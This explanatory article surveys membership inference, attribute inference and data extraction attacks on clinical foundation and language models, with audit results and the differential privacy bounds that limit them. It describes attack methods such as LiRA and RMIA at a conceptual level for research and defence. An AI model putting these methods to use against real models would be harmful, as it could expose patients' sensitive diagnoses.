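# Differential privacy against membership inference in clinical foundation models: what the guarantee covers and what its noise costs

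## Why would it matter that a patient's record was used to train a clinical model?

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular person's data was used to train a machine learning model. Differential privacy is a mathematical property of a training procedure that limits how well any such test can work, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Both matter especially in medicine, because a person's presence in a dataset can itself be medical information.

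### From health records to clinical models

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and procedures, along with doctors' and nurses' notes. A clinical foundation model is a large model that developers train on data from many patients and then adapt to many medical tasks, such as forecasting complications or drafting discharge summaries. Some of these models work on coded events, some on free text, and others on images such as X-rays or tissue slides.

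Pretraining, the first stage of training, usually needs no labels. For example, in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They turned each history into a chronological sequence of tokens, with codes for diagnoses and drugs, a decile for each laboratory value, and a marker for the time between events. The model then learned to predict each token from the ones before it. A model that does this well can also continue a new patient's history, which makes it useful for forecasting.

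Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task, often with the right answers attached. A hospital might fine-tune a general medical model on its own discharge summaries. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found that up to 87% of the content that models had memorised while pretraining on medical text was still there after fine-tuning on a new task. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's model therefore takes on whatever that model had memorised and adds its own patients' data.

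Most developers train on de-identified records, from which they or the hospitals supplying the data have removed names, addresses, record numbers and similar identifiers. In the United States, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two accepted methods. Safe Harbor requires removing a fixed list of identifiers, while Expert Determination requires a specialist to judge that the remaining risk of re-identification is very small.

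Either method leaves medical details in the record, and these can be as distinctive as a name. A dataset may contain only one 61-year-old with a rare clotting disorder, a hip replacement and an admission for pneumonia two weeks later, and that combination goes into training whether or not the name does. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor suits the tables of categories that regulators designed it for but fits clinical notes badly, because the details left in a note still correlate with the patient's identity.

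*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points to theoretical work on why a model meant to learn general patterns would store such a case. Medical data have a long tail of unusual cases, and a model may have to fit the unusual training records closely to do its best on unusual patients later. A model can learn a common condition from thousands of similar patients, but what it learns about a rare condition is close to a description of the individual patient.

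It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is applying a general medical pattern or recalling a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A good model will suggest that diagnosis for a 36-year-old who has a cough and is losing weight. If it also does so for a 36-year-old whose history shows only high blood pressure and a sore knee, and whose record in the training data includes tuberculosis, the model is probably recalling that patient.

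### The membership game

In membership inference, an attacker who has a record and can query a model tries to decide whether the record was in the training data, which is less than getting the model to recall a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed this problem for machine learning, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) states it as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

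1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger picks a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses "in" or "out".

An attacker who guesses at random whether a record was used in training is right half the time. Attackers can often do better because training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so the model tends to be slightly more confident about those than about new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that it was used in training if the error is low. Some records are easy for any model, so better attacks also check how confident other, similar models are about the same record.

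Suppose an attacker tries this on 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack gives each record a score, and the attacker guesses that every record above a chosen cut-off was used in training. A strict cut-off might flag 10 members and 1 non-member, for a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. A looser cut-off might flag 40 members and 15 non-members, and a very loose one 80 members and 50 non-members. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the attack AUC, about 0.70 here. This means the member has the higher score in about 7,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member. An attack AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every member scores higher than every non-member.

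Attack AUC is convenient, but it can mislead badly. An attack that identifies 5 of the 100 members with certainty and has no information about anybody else has an AUC of 0.525, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, even though five people have lost their privacy completely. An attack can also beat chance overall but fail where membership should be clearest. On a standard image classifier, Carlini and colleagues found that the simple error-based attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where membership should have been clearest. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

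Low false positive rates also matter because members are usually a minority of the people an attacker might test. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the strict cut-off in the example finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 99 other people. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that someone was in the data can be much more confident in a positive result than one who tests many people without such a reason.

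### When membership is a diagnosis

Whether a correct guess harms anyone depends on who was in the training data. If developers pretrained a model on the records of a whole country, an attacker learns almost nothing by confirming that a given resident is among them. If they trained it on every admission to one hospital, the attacker learns a little more, namely that the person was once a patient there.

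Membership in a model's training data can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues cite a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's tumour. Everyone in its training data had cancer. The blood results alone may not reveal this, so someone who has a patient's results could learn of the cancer by establishing that the patient's record was used in training. Similarly, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its HIV patients, membership in the fine-tuning data reveals that a patient has HIV, even if membership in the pretraining data reveals nothing sensitive.

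*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) offers two axes for classifying such cases. The first is how much an attacker must already know, from nothing about any particular person to information linked to one, such as a scan, a drug list or a social media post. The second is what the model reveals, from details that somebody could link to a person with outside help to information that identifies the person directly, such as a name.

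One of their scenarios is a pure membership attack. A researcher has a patch of a digital slide from a known patient and uses it to probe a publicly released histopathology model, which analyses microscope images of tissue and was trained on a breast cancer cohort. Compared with matched controls, the model's internal representation of the patch and the calibration of its outputs look unusually like those for training examples. The researcher can infer from this that the patient's specimen was in a breast cancer cohort, even though the model has produced no image, name or label. The scenario is hypothetical, and its placement at "linkable" on both axes is a qualitative judgement.

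### Attribute inference and extraction

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and distinguishes it from stronger attacks that recover some or all of a training record.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a patient's record infers a missing value. *Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who knows that a patient has hypertension and wants to know whether the patient also has osteoarthritis. The attacker measures how probable the word "osteoarthritis" is, given the known terms, under a model fine-tuned on patient notes and under a comparison model whose training data did not include the patient. A high ratio of the first probability to the second suggests that the term is in this patient's note. Against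 one model, the attack flagged 9.5% of the true terms and 2% of the false ones.

The comparison model is needed because some inferences about a patient don't depend on that patient's record being in the training data. Many people with hypertension have osteoarthritis, and a model that has learned this will make the same inference about patients whose records it never processed. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid such inferences, since a correlation that holds in a population holds for everyone in it. A developer can, however, hope to limit the extra information that a model reveals about the people in its training data.

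Data extraction, the attack that reveals the most, gets the model to reproduce training text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and recovered 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the American legal term for identifiable health details. They could check the output against the original records, but an outside attacker cannot, which makes it hard to tell real patients from the plausible fictional ones that language models also generate.

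The attacker generates many candidate texts and runs a membership test on each. According to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, one established method keeps the passages to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. With each false positive, the attacker mistakes a fictional patient for a real one. Even a true match may be useless to the attacker. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found that 36% of the memorised tokens in one of their tests were template text, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

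### Who could attack, and with what

The least privileged attacker is an ordinary user who sends inputs to a company's model through an API and receives predictions. The kind of attack Knolle and colleagues study can work with a single query about the target record, which looks like normal use. The provider can at least log queries, limit their number and close accounts.

None of those controls restrict someone who has downloaded the model's weights. That person can query the model without limit, inspect its internal representations, fine-tune it and pass it on.

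A hospital insider, or an employee of a vendor that works inside the hospital's systems, has less access to the outside world but can often use a more revealing model, since hospitals may fine-tune on notes that still contain names. Harm can also occur in this setting without an attacker. In another scenario from Tonekaboni and colleagues' 2026 paper, a doctor accepts an autocomplete suggestion that inserts a different patient's name and follow-up appointment into the chart.

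One objection is that the attacker in the game above already has the record. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT and a co-author of both Tonekaboni papers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests already has protected data and has little reason to attack a model for more. Ordinary data breaches are also common and are usually an easier way to get the same information.

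The objection works well against attacks that need a patient's complete chart and reveal only one more line of it. It is weaker when the attacker's record reveals little but membership in the cohort is sensitive, as with the blood tests and the cancer model. It also assumes that the attacker needs a full record, and some recent results count against that. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack on emergency department records with most of the 64 features blanked out, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack generally worked less well, but a subset of patients remained highly exposed.

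Ronaghi and colleagues trained a language model on 378,035 family-practice notes. They then gave it only a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location. A billing clerk would know these details, as would a relative who opened an appointment reminder. When the resulting text indicated that the patient had had an abortion, it was correct 98% of the time, in a test group where about half the patients had had one. The model was clearly worse at recovering sensitive diagnoses for matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. Its performance was close to chance when it was given only public facts, such as age and occupation.

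That model is close to a worst case, since its training notes still contained names and every patient in them had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Models trained on de-identified, coded records have been less vulnerable so far. When Stibbe and colleagues prompted theirs with just enough of a history to single out one patient, it disclosed depression no more often for training patients than for others. So a partial record can be enough, but how much of it an attacker needs depends heavily on what the developers left in the training data and on how unusual the patient is.

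## How well do membership attacks work on clinical models trained without noise?

On average, membership attacks on clinical models do only a little better than guessing, but they work almost perfectly on a small number of patients. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the risk patient by patient. The leakage they find depends on the attack they use, and several audits of clinical models have used weak attacks.

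### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simple error-based attack produces many false positives because a record's difficulty is unrelated to whether it was in the training data, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. Any decent model will give a confident, correct answer for a textbook case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, even if the X-ray was not in its training data.

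The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the paper that set out the membership game, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, often called shadow models, on data similar to the target model's, and includes the record in question in the training data for half of them. The attacker then measures each reference model's confidence in the correct answer for that record, and checks whether the target model's confidence is closer to that of the models trained on the record or that of the others.

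To make the comparison, the attacker converts each confidence p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences tend to pile up just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out into something close to a bell curve. Suppose that for one X-ray the logits average 3 (95% confidence) among models that trained on it and 1 (73% confidence) among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model's confidence is 94%, a logit of 2.75, the curve for models that trained on the X-ray is about 4.5 times as high at that point as the curve for the others. The attacker guesses "member" if this likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. For the textbook pneumonia, the two curves would nearly coincide, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

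The two curves also show how exposed that particular record is. If the logits have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ with the record in training, and μ₀ and σ₀ without it, the attack AUC for the record is

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example this comes to 0.92, which is the probability that a model trained on the X-ray is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

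LiRA takes a lot of compute because it usually needs more than 100 reference models. An "offline" version takes less compute. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) needs only one or two reference models. The attacker measures how far the target model's confidence exceeds the reference model's, on the record and on other similar records, and guesses "member" if the excess is larger for the record than for most of the others.

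### Average risk and individual risk

In an audit published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle and colleagues applied these attacks to diagnostic models for seven medical datasets. The AUROC column gives the diagnostic accuracy of a small model trained on half of the patients.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.892 |
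| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions | 0.851 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | unknown | benign, malignant or neither | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | eye disease and its severity | 0.817 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density | 0.936 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | groups of heart conditions | 0.916 |
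| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | admission to hospital | 0.815 |

For each dataset they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record and the rest had not. This let them calculate an attack AUC for every record with the formula above. Most earlier audits attacked a single model and pooled the results for all records, which shows how many members an attacker can find but not whether the same people are always exposed.

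A patient's score is the highest score among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. Taking the highest pushes scores up slightly by chance. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.04, so a woman with 18 mammograms, roughly the average in EMBED, might reach 0.57 by chance, but she would not reach 0.95.

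Knolle and colleagues also trained each model on either all of a patient's records or none of them. In early experiments they had split the data by record, which underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, because a model trained without one of a patient's X-rays had often trained on another that looked much the same.

In aggregate, the attack looked weak on all seven datasets, with ROC curves close to random guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, too few to affect the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, but this did not reveal these patients either, even at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

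The 200-model design measures exposure precisely, but no real attacker would use it. Knolle and colleagues therefore also simulated an outsider with little money attacking two published chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model that someone else had already trained on a Spanish X-ray collection, so the attack required no training and could run without a graphics processor. The attack AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

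Part of the success in those two figures may come from telling two hospitals apart, because all the members came from one and all the non-members from the other. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face the same mixture. That is fair, but an attacker who already knows where an X-ray was taken gains nothing from recognising the hospital.

Larger models exposed many more patients. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as a patient. With the smallest network, no photograph reached an attack AUC of 0.95. The share that did was about 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a bigger and more flexible design) working on images 64 pixels wide, and 1 in 10 with the same transformer on images 128 pixels wide. That last model was also much better at diagnosis. Between the last two models, the images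 became more detailed but the architecture stayed the same, so the number of parameters can't fully explain the increase in exposure. On CheXpert, which is more than ten times larger, exposure also rose with model size but stayed lower.

As with the emergency records, an attacker does not need the whole electrocardiogram. Some patients in PTB-XL kept high scores when Knolle and colleagues blanked out all of the twelve leads except lead I, which is roughly what a smartwatch records.

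### Small groups carry more of the risk

Knolle and colleagues then compared the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC in each dataset with the full dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, this top 1% included 126% more patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, than their share of the data would predict. It also included 31% more Black patients and 18% more patients with cancer than expected.

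The pattern is more extreme in the mammograms. Most women in EMBED had normal results, and the models learned only to predict breast density, without access to tumour findings. Even so, images with a finding suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole dataset (+1,179%), and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common (+755%). A suspicious finding presumably makes an image unusual enough that the model fits it individually, whatever its density label.

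Across comparisons, the large excesses were mostly in groups that contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records. However, group size correlated only weakly to moderately with excess risk, so it is at most part of the explanation. Some of the comparisons also overlap. For example, breast density differs between racial groups, which probably confounds the results for race in EMBED. The percentages are also relative, since they describe the makeup of the most exposed 1%. In a dataset where few people are exposed at all, a doubled share of that 1% is still a small number of people.

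This pattern makes the average even less useful to a hospital deciding whether to release a model, because the patients at greatest risk often have rare or stigmatised conditions, and disclosure would harm them most.

### Tests on EHR and language models

All the models in that audit give a diagnosis or a prediction for a single record. Audits of models that generate records or text have mostly found weaker signals.

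Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a foundation model trained on the coded records in MIMIC-IV. They gave it 10,000 samples from the training and test patients, using up to 1,024 tokens of each history, and scored each sample by the average log probability of its least likely tokens. Training on a record should make the model assign somewhat higher probabilities to even its oddest events. Training samples scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

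The researchers also tested whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses after they had removed the related codes from the prompt. Given only a patient's age, it never predicted one in more than 30% of its continuations, the threshold they had chosen as a warning sign. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it passed that threshold for a mental health diagnosis in 202 cases and was right in 72% of them. Good forecasting would produce the same result, so this can't establish memorisation by itself. In one more suspicious case, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations from a prompt describing a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. To separate recall from forecasting, the researchers changed the age in such prompts. In the examples they present, the prediction changed little at similar ages, which suggests that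 the model was using a general pattern.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on Llemr, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about patients' records. It compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data with 10,000 held-out pairs. The simple error-based attack had an AUC of 0.539 and identified 1.46% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of several attacks based on the least likely tokens had an AUC of 0.549.

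They then reworded every question and answer and reran the error-based attack, since an outsider would rarely have the exact training text. The AUC was 0.540, almost unchanged, so the weak signal does not depend on exact wording. It might come from memorised facts, or from a small difference between the two sets of questions that is unrelated to training.

One study of a clinical language model found a much stronger signal, but it tested attribute inference rather than membership inference. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with appointment details, the area under the curve for HIV was 0.82 for patients in the training data and about 0.50 for matched patients outside it. For abortion, it was 0.91 for patients in the training data and about 0.62 for those outside it. The gap between the two groups, which measures what training on a patient's notes added, averaged 0.22 across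 six sensitive diagnoses.

Membership attacks on models of heart recordings varied in success across datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of model that turn an electrocardiogram into a list of numbers for other software to use. When an attacker could read those numbers, the attack reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 against two of the four models on the two cohorts with the most severe leakage. On SHAREE, the largest dataset, the same attack's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.69.

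The perfect scores are hard to interpret. All the non-members came from other datasets, recorded with different equipment and at different sampling rates, so the attack may only have recognised the source of the recording. The small cohorts also contain too few people to measure a 1% false positive rate properly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and argue that learning which institution supplied the data is itself a privacy risk.

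### Why the signals are weaker

Research on general language models offers three explanations. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this partly to very large datasets and few passes over them, which give a model little opportunity to fit any one text closely. They also pointed out that members and non-members are hard to separate, because texts outside the training set often share long passages with texts in it. Clinical notes contain many such passages. In Ronaghi and colleagues' tests, 45% of the memorised regions also appeared in other patients' notes.

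The third explanation is that the attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, each with up to a billion parameters, on web text. LiRA clearly beat guessing where weaker attacks often had not, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text proportionate to their size.

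Under those conditions, larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. This result differs from Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical images, probably because they trained larger models on the same images, while Hayes and colleagues gave larger models more data.

The attack worked better when the model made more passes over its training data. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset, then trained the same architecture for two passes over half of it, keeping the total amount of training equal. The attack AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. This helps to explain the results of Ronaghi and colleagues, whose model made three passes over its notes. Doctors also copy text from one note into the next, so the model processed many sentences far more than three times.

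MIMIC-IV covers a few hundred thousand patients, which is tiny compared with the text used to train a general language model, so dataset size alone is little reason to think EHR models are safe from membership attacks. Tonekaboni and colleagues and Nemecek and colleagues both used attacks without reference models and reported results for the whole sample. If their models had exposed one patient in 1,000, neither test would have been likely to detect it. Their results show that such attacks mostly fail on an average patient, but they provide little evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

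### Do strong attacks assume too much?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) make the opposite criticism, that LiRA exaggerates the danger. They argue that earlier tests attacked badly overfitted models and set the attacker's threshold using the target model's own training data, which an outsider would not have. Those tests also assumed that half of all candidates were members, and rarely checked whether a retrained model would expose the same people.

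They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 256 reference models. They first trained the target in the usual way, then added stronger measures against overfitting, and finally also started from a pretrained model. The last two columns give the share of the attacker's "member" guesses that were right at a much stricter threshold, set without the target's data.

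| Training | Test accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Correct guesses if 10% are members | Correct guesses if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Better training made the model more accurate and the attack less reliable. The attack was also unstable. Of the images it flagged in at least one of 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, it flagged just 7.6% in all 12.

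The objection about overfitting applies poorly to the *Nature* audit. Knolle and colleagues used weight decay, applied data augmentation on all five image datasets, and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data, yet they still found highly exposed patients. Their most exposed model had even been pretrained on 14 million ordinary photographs, although Jebreel and colleagues found such pretraining protective. The two results don't contradict each other, because Jebreel and colleagues expect these defences to fail where data are scarce or some classes are rare. Medical datasets are often like that, whereas Jebreel and colleagues tested on photographs, traffic signs and shopping records.

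The objection about instability is also much weaker here. Each patient's score in the audit summarises 200 separately trained models, so a score of 0.95 means the patient stays exposed when the model is retrained. Jebreel and colleagues themselves found that LiRA's ranking of images by vulnerability was fairly stable, even though the small set above a strict threshold kept changing.

Their point that members are rare is harder to answer. Suppose a patient has an attack AUC of 0.95 and the two bell curves are equally wide. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack would detect that patient's membership 50% of the time. A positive result would raise the probability that the patient was in the data from 10% to about 85%, or from 1% to about 34%. Even "near-perfect" exposure therefore gives an outsider a strong suspicion at best, unless other information already points to the patient, as it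 may well for a relative or an employer.

The audit also favors the attacker in one way. It calculates each score from models trained on the same hospital's data, so it measures how far apart the two curves are but not how hard they are to estimate from outside. The attack on the open X-ray models faced that difficulty and had modest success. Training the reference models is less of an obstacle. Jebreel and colleagues trained 256 small ones in about 29 hours, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) found that AI agents could carry out a written security audit, including a membership test with reference models, without human help.

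### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that a model leaks, but a failed attack does not rule out leaks that another attack could find. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker who applied one confidence threshold to every image found 0.097% of the normally trained model's members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than chance. LiRA found 10.3% of the same model's members, about 100 times as many.

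Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it, so a model that resists membership attacks may still be vulnerable to extraction. Keeping the data in separate hospitals during training, as in federated learning, does not prevent these attacks, because they target the finished model.

A hospital's audit can only test attacks that already exist. Covering future attacks requires a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure. When Knolle and colleagues trained their models with such a guarantee, the patients' scores in the *Nature* audit fell.

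## What does differential privacy guarantee against a membership attack?

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's data can change the result of training, so it also limits how much anyone can learn from the trained model about whether that patient's data was used. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the limit. A hospital will usually want a more concrete figure, such as the highest success rate an attacker could reach, and that figure depends heavily on the method used to calculate it from ε and δ.

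### The definition

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, illustrate differential privacy with a hospital that publishes its patients' average cholesterol level. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and limits each reading to between 100 and 300. Swapping one patient for another can move the average by at most 0.2. Before publishing, the hospital adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so an average of 195.0 might come out as 195.1 or 194.8. The published average is still accurate enough for most purposes, but someone who knows the other 999 readings can work out the last one only to within about 200, the width of the whole range.

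Training a model is a more complicated calculation on patients' data, but the same definition covers it. Let M be a randomised procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and E any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any given outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Ignoring δ, that factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from randomness in the procedure, such as the noise. A developer can also treat everything one patient contributed as a single unit, which gives a stronger guarantee.

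The allowance δ is there because Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition without it for any finite ε, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out. The ratio between the heights of two slightly shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails, so at a few very unlikely outputs it will exceed any fixed bound.

δ has to be tiny. A procedure that published each patient's complete record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and with 100,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 1,000 it would expose about 100 of them. Developers therefore often set δ below one divided by the number of records.

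### From ε to a limit on the attacker

In the membership game, the attacker examines a model and answers "in" or "out". However sophisticated the method, it divides all possible models into those that lead to "in" and those that lead to "out". Let E be the models that lead to "in". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the record produces a model in E, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training without it does. Substituting these into the definition gives

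TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the models that lead to "out". Training without the record produces one of these with probability 1 − FPR, and training with it does so with probability 1 − TPR. So 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to a mirror-image limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Both limits hold, so the lower one is the effective limit. At a false positive rate of 1%, and with a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members if ε = 1 and 20% if ε = 3. If ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the first limit is far above 100%. The second is 99.97%, so neither usefully limits the attacker.

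Leaving δ aside, differential privacy limits how much a trained model can change an attacker's estimate of the odds that a patient was in the training data, to a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A model trained with ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 9, or a 23% chance. With ε = 8, the chance could rise as high as 99.7%.

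SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, said in June 2026 that developers often choose an ε between 5 and 10 to keep their results useful. At those values, the maximum risk under the standard conversion can be as high as 99%, yet attacks in practice often fail even when ε is 100. Part of the gap between the calculated maximum and the attack results comes from the conversion itself.

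### A tighter limit for Gaussian noise

The 99.97% limit covers the leakiest procedure that could satisfy ε = 8. DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks privately, leaks less because it adds Gaussian noise at every training step.

Dong and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off for Gaussian noise. Imagine that the attacker receives a single number. It comes from a bell curve centred on 0 if the record was out of the training data, and from one centred on μ if the record was in, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A larger μ makes the two cases easier to tell apart. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a record is at least as hard as this guessing task, which means that

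TPR ≤ Φ( μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) )

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) is the cut-off that a fraction FPR of non-members would exceed. For a false positive rate of 1%, it is 2.33. The attack AUC is at most Φ(μ/√2), the formula for a single record's attack AUC with both standard deviations set to 1. For a single published statistic, μ is the largest change one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the cholesterol example, μ is 0.2/0.2, or 1.

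A DP-SGD run combines hundreds or thousands of noisy steps on random batches of data. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined trade-off of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian curve, much as the sum of many dice rolls approaches a bell curve. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applied the idea to neural networks. Early such calculations used an approximation that could understate the privacy loss.

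*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) solves that problem by calculating a value of μ that never understates the privacy loss. The resulting curve matched the exact one almost perfectly in the DP-SGD settings the paper examined. In one of these, a photograph classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, no attack can identify more than 61% of members at a false positive rate of 10%. The bound from ε and δ alone is above 99.9%.

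Gomez and colleagues convert ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to μ = 1.67. At a false positive rate of 1%, the highest possible true positive rate is then Φ(1.67 − 2.33), or about 26%. The highest possible attack AUC is Φ(1.67/√2), or about 0.88. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, using their values of μ.

| ε (with δ = 10⁻⁵) | μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian curve | Highest attack AUC, Gaussian curve |
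|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 55% | 8.0% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.99% | 37% | 0.92 |

These figures are upper limits, and most real attacks will fall well short of them, but in privacy audits, attackers who could design the entire training dataset have come close. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private, which puts ε = 8 on the less private side of borderline. The attack on the X-ray in the earlier LiRA example, where the two bell curves were two standard deviations apart and the AUC was 0.92, would be within the limit for ε = 10.

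The Gaussian figures apply to DP-SGD and similar methods. If only a procedure's ε and δ are known, it could leak as much as the cruder limits allow. Comparing values of ε with different values of δ is also misleading. For instance, ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26, which is slightly more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵, where μ = 1.31. A hospital comparing two vendors' models would do better to ask both vendors for μ.

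### Why it became the standard

These limits don't depend on how the attacker decides between "in" and "out", so they apply to any attack, including LiRA, RMIA and attacks not yet invented, however much computing power the attacker has.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker already knows. Because the definition compares two fixed datasets, it covers an attacker who has the target's full record and every other record in the training data. A hospital therefore doesn't have to guess what a relative, an employer or a data broker might know about a patient.

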